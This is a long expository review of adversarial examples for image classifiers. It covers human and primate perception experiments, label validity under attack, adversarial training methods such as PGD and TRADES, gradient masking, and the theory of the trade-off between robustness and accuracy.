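Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they gave each one an extra first layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. They let each pixel value change by up to 32/255, an ℓ∞ limit four times the usual one for CIFAR-10. People could see the changes but could generally still recognise the object if they had time to look.

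The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that limited further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify it as a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. Any visible change might cause errors just by degrading the picture, so as a control, some pictures carried the same change flipped upside down. The flipped changes altered fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two networks outside the original ten.

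Most participants were less accurate with the real attack than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. Its first experiment had the same design and the same numbers of participants, so this is probably the same data.

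In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the image had been altered towards more than half the time, which poor picture quality alone would not explain.

The effect mostly disappears when people have unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the flipped controls, and some of that difference may be because the changes covered important parts of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why time helps. The brain's feedback connections may correct the error, or people may have other weaknesses that attacks on networks without such connections don't find. They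 could not tell from their experiment which explanation was right.

### Small biases with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in how the two versions were altered. In one experiment, for example, one version of an omelette photo might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants' choices shifted with whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they can't simply have been picking the sharper or more distorted picture.

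Across the three experiments, people choosing between two nearly identical pictures picked the one the attack favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The bias grew with the budget and was measurable even at 2/255. In the omelette-style experiment at that budget, people followed the attack on 52% of trials, while a neural network that the attacker had not used followed it on 85.3%. People made few errors when naming what a single altered picture showed, even at 16/255.

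The design matters because earlier evidence of agreement between people and machines might have a simpler explanation. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the labels machines gave to images designed to fool machines, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. Such guessing is less likely to explain a bias between two versions of the same photograph that differ only faintly.

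### Attacks made on robust models

The largest effects on people come from attacks on models that are hard to fool. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs using either a standard ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and insect.

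The attacks could change a 224-by-224-pixel picture by an ℓ2 distance of up to 30, or about 20/255 per colour value if spread evenly. Random noise of that size hardly affects what people see, and two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Changes computed on the standard model had little effect on people. With changes computed on a robust model trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The effect was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

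This would be expected if standard models rely on non-robust features that people ignore, while fooling a robust model takes a more visible change. In the experiment, image changes had to be about twice as large for people as for a separately trained robust network to alter their answers equally often.

It isn't clear, though, that these people were fooled. If an attack gives a dog the features of a frog, "frog" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, cite an argument by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues that with an ℓ2 budget above 20, anyone can change people's answers by pasting in another object, without using a model. But Gaziv and colleagues found a weaker pull towards the target category at a budget of about 9, and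 showed that blending in a photograph of that category had no such effect within the budget of 30. Attacks made with a robust model therefore change what people see much more efficiently than simple blending does, but the 90% figure is not a rate of human mistakes in the usual sense.

### Neurons that react to changes people cannot see

Guo and colleagues measured how small changes to pictures affect a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. They fitted a neural network to recordings from 21 sites and designed the changes by attacking the network rather than the brain itself. They then showed the monkey each altered picture for 100 milliseconds. Over six days, they used the new recordings to improve the network and the attacks.

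For each site, the researchers compared the largest change in response with how much the response normally varies between pictures. By this measure, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. Because the attacks relied on an imperfect copy of the monkey's neurons, the neurons' true sensitivity could only be higher.

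The sites responded even to changes with an ℓ2 size of 1, which is smaller than the change from turning a single black pixel white. In a separate test, 50 people detected such changes with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Changes with an average size of about 4 could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite category.

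Herzog (2022) objects in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that a visual system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not, for instance because a later stage combines many responses and corrects the errors. Guo and colleagues also considered this possibility, along with the possibility that primates recognise objects less reliably than people assume. Their experiment doesn't favour either, because it measured neural responses and not the monkey's judgements. There is even less evidence for the human brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) describes the effect of tailored noise on human brain responses as unknown.

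### When an attack changes the right answer

If an attack can change what people see, the original label may no longer be correct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the images.

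The three people gave the original label for about 64% of these pictures on average, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. The researchers assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 pictures, as the model had. On that assumption, people would agree with the original labels on 90.46% of the attacked test set, close to the ceiling that the paper's scaling laws predict for models.

A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four participants (three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Many of the others no longer clearly showed anything.

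A benchmark that keeps the old labels can penalise a sensible answer. If an attack makes a blurry horse look like a deer to everyone, a model must still answer "horse" to score the point. A model with human-like vision could then never score 100%, so the gap between its score and 100% would exaggerate how far it fell short of people. Removing the 727 invalid pictures raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Adversarial training also keeps the original labels, so it can have the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid pictures too.

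These figures are rough. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that many are hard to recognise even before an attack. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and their instructions and expectations may differ from those of other people. They examined only pictures that the model had got wrong, so removing invalid ones could only raise its score. The 90% does not measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted the model. The study makes a good case for checking whether attacked pictures still fit their labels, but the share that do not probably varies with the model, the budget and the resolution.

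### People can be nudged, but are not as easy to fool

The experiments are evidence that tailored changes to an image can nudge people's answers, but not that people are as easy to fool as standard models. Small changes that overturn a standard model's answer usually leave people naming the original object. Robust models are closer to people in that larger changes are needed to affect their answers, but they still categorise many pictures differently than people do.

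Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared how people and models labelled 1,008 pictures from an image generator. They optimised each picture so that two robust ImageNet models would give it different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. An individual's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 85% to 87% of the time. The four models used to make the pictures matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

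The average for the four models had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two models could agree with a person on any given picture. In the experiment, none of the four stood out as more human-like than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's predictions, that model scored about 86% to 88%. The researchers also tested 17 robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, models with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree with people more often.

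Models can also keep the right label when people would no longer recognise the picture. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures without changing the attacked network's answer. When the changes had an ℓ2 size of 16, that network still labelled every picture correctly, but a separately trained network got only 48.5% right. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the attacked network, though five is too few to say by how much. Adversarial training did not make this attack less successful.

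The human experiments may all underestimate how vulnerable people are, because none could attack a brain directly. People could have undiscovered weaknesses, like a model tested only with black-box attacks. Reznik and colleagues point out that these weaknesses might differ from person to person, which would make them especially hard to find. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) describes the closest substitute for a direct attack, which is to fit a model to one person's answers and use it to design pictures for that person. In the paper's experiment with natural images, fitting the model to individuals improved its accuracy by only about 2%, so the method remained far from the direct access that an attacker has to a neural network.

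## How adversarial training works and how much ordinary accuracy it gives up

People resist most small tailored changes without training, but neural networks need to be trained on examples of them, which is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed generating these examples with their one-step attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used PGD instead, and most later work builds on their version.

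### One training step

The goal is to find weights θ that keep the expected worst-case loss as low as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by picking, for each picture, the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer problem by picking weights that keep the loss low even against that attacker. A network whose worst-case loss was close to zero would resist every allowed change, whatever method someone used to find it.

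Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for the ideal attacker. A training step on a batch of pictures goes like this:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every colour value, so that the attack starts from a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD from there for a set number of steps, each time moving every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss and pulling back any value that has left the budget.
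3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The network changes slightly after each batch, so the attack on the next batch has to start from scratch. The attack could be made stronger by running it from several random points and keeping the result that is worst for the network. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in this during training, because each picture already gets a new random start on every pass through the data.

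Step 3 needs justification because it treats the attacked picture as fixed, although the attacker would respond to the new weights with a different change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that if the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum, the direction that lowers the loss on the worst picture also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for real networks, but in the experiments the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily, so the method seems to work well enough without the guarantee.

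The other worry is that PGD might get stuck at a mediocre attack while a much stronger one exists nearby. To check, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and when the published model was later tested with AutoAttack, its accuracy was less than two points lower.

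### Settings and computing cost

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255 each. Seven such steps can move a pixel value by 14/255, nearly all the way across the 16/255 range that the budget allows. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Later work on CIFAR-10 commonly used ten steps. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, for example, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained with ten steps for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 128 pictures.

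The attack takes up most of the computing time. An ordinary training step runs a batch forwards through the network to get the loss, then backwards to get the slopes. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward run, so ten attack steps and one weight update take eleven pairs of runs instead of one. The true multiple can be somewhat lower, because the attack needs slopes for the pixels but not for the weights. If the forward run, the slopes passed back through the layers and the slopes for the weights each take one unit of time, an ordinary step takes three units and an adversarial one takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, nearly eight times as many. Adversarial training should therefore take about eight to eleven times as long, depending on how efficiently the software handles the attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*,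 put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold.

Some methods speed up adversarial training by updating the picture and the network together instead of finishing the attack first. This works because a single backward pass can supply gradients for both the pixels and the weights. Using fewer or cruder attack steps also saves time, but it is riskier because the network may learn to resist only the crude attack.

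### TRADES and its adjustable weight

PGD training offers no direct control over how much ordinary accuracy to give up, apart from changing the budget. Zhang and colleagues designed a method called TRADES to provide one. They start by splitting a model's errors under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered pictures that the model mislabels. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it labels correctly but that are close enough to the boundary between two labels for an attacker to push them across. A standard model has a very small natural error and a very large boundary error.

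The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The right-hand term measures how far an attacker can move the network's output from its output on that picture. The right-hand term doesn't use the correct label, so it rewards the network for being consistent, whether or not it is right. When β is close to zero, this amounts to ordinary training. When β is very large, the network is trained almost entirely for consistency, which it can achieve perfectly by giving every picture the same label.

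Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to the picture before the first step of the attack inside TRADES. Without the noise, the two outputs would be identical and the slope would be zero, so the attack could not start.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of the weight β, which they write as 1/λ. The robust accuracies below are for a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

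| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Further down the table, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 15. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount but raises robust accuracy by only 2.4 points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are so easy to tell apart.

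TRADES also seems to gain more robustness for the accuracy it gives up. On a wider network with β at 1, it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with the 87.30% and 47.04% that Zhang and colleagues list for the method of Mądry and colleagues. With β at 6, it reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is lower under AutoAttack, but TRADES still has a clear advantage. In tests by Waseda and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had 81.25% clean accuracy and 48.54% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.77% and 42.42% for plain PGD training.

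### Overfitting to the training attack

A network can lower its training loss by exploiting a weakness in the attack instead of becoming robust. This happens when it is trained against the one-step attack with a large budget, because a single step from the original picture can produce only a very restricted set of altered pictures, and the network learns to recognise those. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on unaltered pictures too. When the budget is small, one step ends up near where PGD would, so one-step training is a reasonable substitute.

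Someone who tests only with the attack used in training won't notice the problem. Mądry and colleagues cite earlier work that reported 70% accuracy when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.7, but that work tested only the one-step attack. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier could reach that accuracy against every attack within the 0.7 limit.

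Training on PGD doesn't always prevent gradient masking either. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed this on MNIST in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Their network, trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold in its first layer. This does defend against ℓ∞ attacks, because most of a digit's background is black and the attacker can't lift a black pixel past the threshold. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can easily do so by concentrating the change on a few pixels, but PGD has no gradient to follow towards such a change because the slope is zero everywhere below the threshold.

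The filter therefore hides the gradient, like the broken defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, but it arose through training and nobody designed it. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with ℓ2 versions of PGD and concluded that it withstood changes up to a size of 4.5. When Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that need no gradient, their own network of the same design kept only 11.3% accuracy at a size of 2.

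They then trained a network on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, where ℓ1 limits the sum of all changes. This network again hid its gradient. It truly resisted the ℓ∞ attacks but only appeared to resist the others, and its accuracy was about 50% once gradient-free attacks were included. The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks alone had a lower loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than networks trained on those attacks, so hiding the gradient met the training objective better than real resistance did.

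Certified methods avoid this problem because they don't rely on an attack. They compute a limit on how much a network's scores could move under any change within the budget, and count a picture as safe only if the right label would still score highest, so a stronger attack can't later lower the result. But training a network to satisfy such limits greatly reduces its accuracy, and Tramèr and Boneh described the guarantees available in 2019 as much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training achieves. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model that Wong and colleagues had trained with such a method classified 27.07% of pictures correctly when they were clean and 23.54% under PGD.

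### Changes that the training left out

Even real robustness usually covers only the kind of change used in training. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy against them. When the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ change and an ℓ1 change for each picture, accuracy dropped to 16.4%. When the choice was between an ℓ∞ change and rotating the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels, accuracy was 8.7%. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had no resistance to ℓ∞ attacks.

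Training on both kinds of attack helps a great deal. The best results came from attacking each picture in both ways and training on whichever version had the higher loss. The resulting networks kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, and 65.7% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ changes and rotations. If covering both attacks involved no loss of accuracy, these figures could have been as high as 66.2% and 71.0%, which networks specialised in the harder attack of each pair achieved. Covering both therefore lowered accuracy by about five points. Computing time also grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

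Both networks classified their training pictures perfectly, so the shortfall appeared only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because training didn't find features that withstand both kinds of attack. They proved that no such features exist in a simple artificial task, where each input has one strong feature that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features that are mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label.

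A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists ℓ∞ attacks, which can change each value only slightly, but an ℓ1 attack can use all of its allowed change to reverse that one feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features resists ℓ1 attacks, which can't change them all, but an ℓ∞ attack can push every one of them slightly the wrong way. At the attack sizes in the proof, any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, so none does better than always giving the same answer. A similar result holds for ℓ∞ attacks and rotations, because a rotation can move the strong feature out of the position the classifier relies on.

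Photographs are much more complicated than this task, and a loss of five points is far from a complete conflict. Still, training a network against two kinds of attack does not necessarily protect it against their combination. Tramèr and Boneh gave an attacker part of each budget, so it could slightly rotate a picture and slightly alter its colours. Accuracy for the network trained on both attacks fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same kind of mixture reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

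### The cost on ordinary pictures

In conference slides on their work, Waseda and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 with standard training labelled 94.17% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 0% of attacked ones. With adversarial training, it labelled 82.45% of clean pictures correctly, 11.72 points lower, and 50.04% of attacked ones. They don't name the attack, but it was probably milder than AutoAttack, under which the similar network in their paper labelled 42.42% of attacked pictures correctly.

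The loss of ordinary accuracy looks larger when measured in mistakes. On the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, the standard model gets 583 wrong without an attack and the robust model 1,755, about three times as many. Under attack, the standard model gets all 10,000 wrong and the robust model 4,996. Those 4,996 errors include the 1,755 pictures the robust model gets wrong without an attack (its natural error). It classifies the other 3,241 correctly until an attacker alters them enough to cross its decision boundary.

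Bigger networks lose less ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 points. Their much smaller MNIST network went from 99.2% to 98.8%, so an easy task can make up for limited size up to a point. But when they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every digit the same label, although they could learn to classify the digits well from unaltered pictures.

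Most papers on robust training report a robust model's clean accuracy but not what the same network would have scored under standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies the missing comparison for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. It subtracts several reference accuracies from each model's clean accuracy. One set of references comes from the public rankings of standard classifiers on the website Papers with Code: the best model, the median, and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that used extra training data. Another is the best standard model available in the year the robust model appeared.

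The most informative comparison is with the accuracy of a standard model of the same architecture, because the other comparisons also reflect differences in network design. Where Bunzel found no published figure for the same architecture, he used the figure for a similar one. The table gives average gaps in percentage points, with the number of exact architecture matches in brackets.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
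|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

Comparing a robust model with the best standard model overstates how much accuracy robust training gives up. The best standard model scores 99.50% on CIFAR-10, and few people working on robustness use an architecture that could reach this score under any training. Comparing models with comparable architectures removes roughly a third to a half of the gap. The year of the standard model makes little difference, because standard accuracy on these benchmarks was already close to its present level by 2020 or 2022.

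The right-hand column is more reliable than the one beside it, especially for CIFAR-100. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy, which would put the proxy at 95.34%. He gives the same figure for that proxy on CIFAR-10, a far easier test with a tenth as many classes, so the CIFAR-100 comparison seems to use a CIFAR-10 accuracy. The exact matches in the right-hand column avoid this proxy, but there are only ten of them.

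Similar accuracy gaps can also mean very different relative increases in error on different benchmarks. On ImageNet, a gap of 8.5 points raises the average error rate from about 18% to 27%, an increase of about half. On CIFAR-10, a slightly smaller gap more than doubles it, from about 5% to more than 12%. The smaller loss under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 doesn't make it a better tradeoff, because that budget restricts the attacker more.

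The leading models do considerably better than the averages. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attacks has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, which are more than 6 and 31 points higher, respectively, than the scores of the model Mądry and colleagues published. The best clean and robust scores are 95.51% and 87.28% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks, 75.13% and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and 78.80% and 62.12% on ImageNet. More data and larger networks account for much of this progress. But the most robust models still trail the best standard models in clean accuracy, by 5.90 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks and 12.20 points on ImageNet.

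In two cases, a robust model is slightly more accurate than its matched standard model, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks and by 0.39 on ImageNet. Both are weak evidence. The CIFAR-10 case depends on a proxy, and in the exact matches for that setting the robust model is at least 0.84 points less accurate. The ImageNet case is an exact match, but for exact matches Bunzel took the standard model's accuracy from published models instead of training both versions the same way, and for some ImageNet networks he chose an older training recipe over an improved one.

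That choice probably makes the loss of ordinary accuracy from robust training look smaller than it is. So does the additional data used to train about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models, which the matched standard models generally did not have. Other weaknesses could bias the results in either direction. *VanillaBench* is a preprint by a single researcher, 94 of its 184 architecture matches are proxies, and its newest robust models date from 2024. It also contains careless mistakes, such as a figure caption that puts the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64%, while the tables give an average of 87.49%. The overall pattern is still believable, because the exact matches agree with what Mądry and colleagues measured on their own network, where robust training at 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points. The estimates for CIFAR-100 are much less certain.

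### Where attacked pictures raise accuracy

Training on attacked pictures can sometimes improve ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet networks on clean and attacked pictures together, using a method they call AdvProp. The ordinary accuracy of their largest network, EfficientNet-B8, rose from 84.8% to 85.5%. It outscored a network with more than nine times as many weights that other researchers had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

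AdvProp depends on batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals using their average and spread. Clean and attacked pictures produce signals with different averages and spreads, so a single layer shared by both fits neither well. AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for each kind of picture, while training all the other weights on both. After training, the developer discards the layers for attacked pictures.

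The gains were larger on difficult pictures. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, lists improvements for EfficientNet-B7 of 0.7 points on ImageNet itself, 6.5 on a version with blur, noise and other damage, 7.0 on a set of especially hard photographs, and 4.8 on pictures with altered textures. Attacked pictures seem to act as extra, harder training data. Generating them takes additional computation, which *Fast AdvProp* (2022) was designed to reduce.

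AdvProp's higher accuracy probably comes without much protection against a determined attacker, because it keeps the normalisation layers for clean pictures. Waseda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with separate normalisation layers in much the same way, but kept the layers for attacked pictures because their aim was robustness. With those layers, the network had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under PGD. When they switched to the layers for clean pictures and left every other weight alone, clean accuracy rose to 92.84% and robust accuracy fell to 1.98%.

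Robust models can also be a better starting point for other tasks. Developers often use transfer learning, which means taking a network trained on ImageNet and adapting it to a smaller dataset. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and standard networks adapted to twelve classification tasks, and also to finding and outlining objects in pictures. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones despite being less accurate on ImageNet, so a loss of accuracy on ImageNet need not carry over to the developer's own task. One possible reason is that features an attacker can't easily reverse are more likely to indicate the same thing in a new set of pictures.

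Accuracy and robustness can rise together for a while without adversarial training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard image network to new datasets in seven ways and tracked both measures throughout, testing robustness using PGD with a very small budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, an image dataset with 256 classes, robust accuracy rose to about 25% in the first 400 training steps, then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy settled near 90%.

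Li and colleagues think the network first uses robust features it already has, and later learns fragile ones specific to the new images. Robustness declined mildly on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes the network already knew from its original training. It declined much more steeply on a set of 200 bird species, where telling the classes apart depends on fine detail. For most of the datasets, robustness fell most as the network gained its last few points of clean accuracy.

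## Why robustness and accuracy conflict, and whether they must

Robust training nearly always lowers ordinary accuracy on image benchmarks. The task itself may force this trade-off, in which case no method can avoid it. Alternatively, accurate and robust classifiers may exist, but today's data and training methods don't produce them. Sometimes a sensible answer is also an error under the usual definition of robustness. Each explanation is true of some task, so the question is how far each applies to photographs.

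### A task that forces the choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task simple enough to settle the matter by proof. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$, which equals the label with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each of which follows a bell curve centred very slightly on the label's side of zero:

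$$x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise a hundredfold, to a standard deviation of 0.01. The average is then centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely heavily on this average.

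Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 0.06, which is small compared with the noise in each weak feature. The attacker can move the centre of every weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

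One might hope to combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is impossible. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η. When $p$ is 0.95, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The most accurate classifier on clean data weighs both kinds of feature and reaches about 99.95%, which leaves it with at most about 1% under attack.

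The proof works because the attacker can disguise one class as the other. When an input is labelled +1 and its strong feature is correct, the attacker leaves that feature alone and shifts the weak ones to centre on −0.03. Inputs like this also occur naturally, when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong. The classifier cannot tell the disguised inputs from the natural ones, so it has to treat them alike. The natural ones make up 5% of the data, and the attacker can disguise the other 95%. Giving up one point of clean accuracy on the natural ones can therefore gain the classifier up to 19 points of robust accuracy.

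The theorem holds for every possible classifier, even with unlimited data. It requires that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can reverse all the weak ones. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy.

The training method determines which of these classifiers a developer gets. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a common type of linear classifier and with the weak features made slightly stronger, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both. Linear classifiers for MNIST digits behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As the researchers added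 less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### Classes that are far enough apart

An attacker can't disguise one class as another if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most ε, and any two inputs with different labels differ by more than 2ε. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because an altered input is at most ε from its own class and more than ε from any other. Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in real image datasets are separated by more than the usual limits on an attacker's changes, and concluded that accurate, robust classifiers exist for them.

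This is a good argument against assuming that the theorem holds for photographs. But building the classifier it describes requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, and a developer has only a sample. Two uncollected pictures from different classes might also be closer together than any such pair in the dataset.

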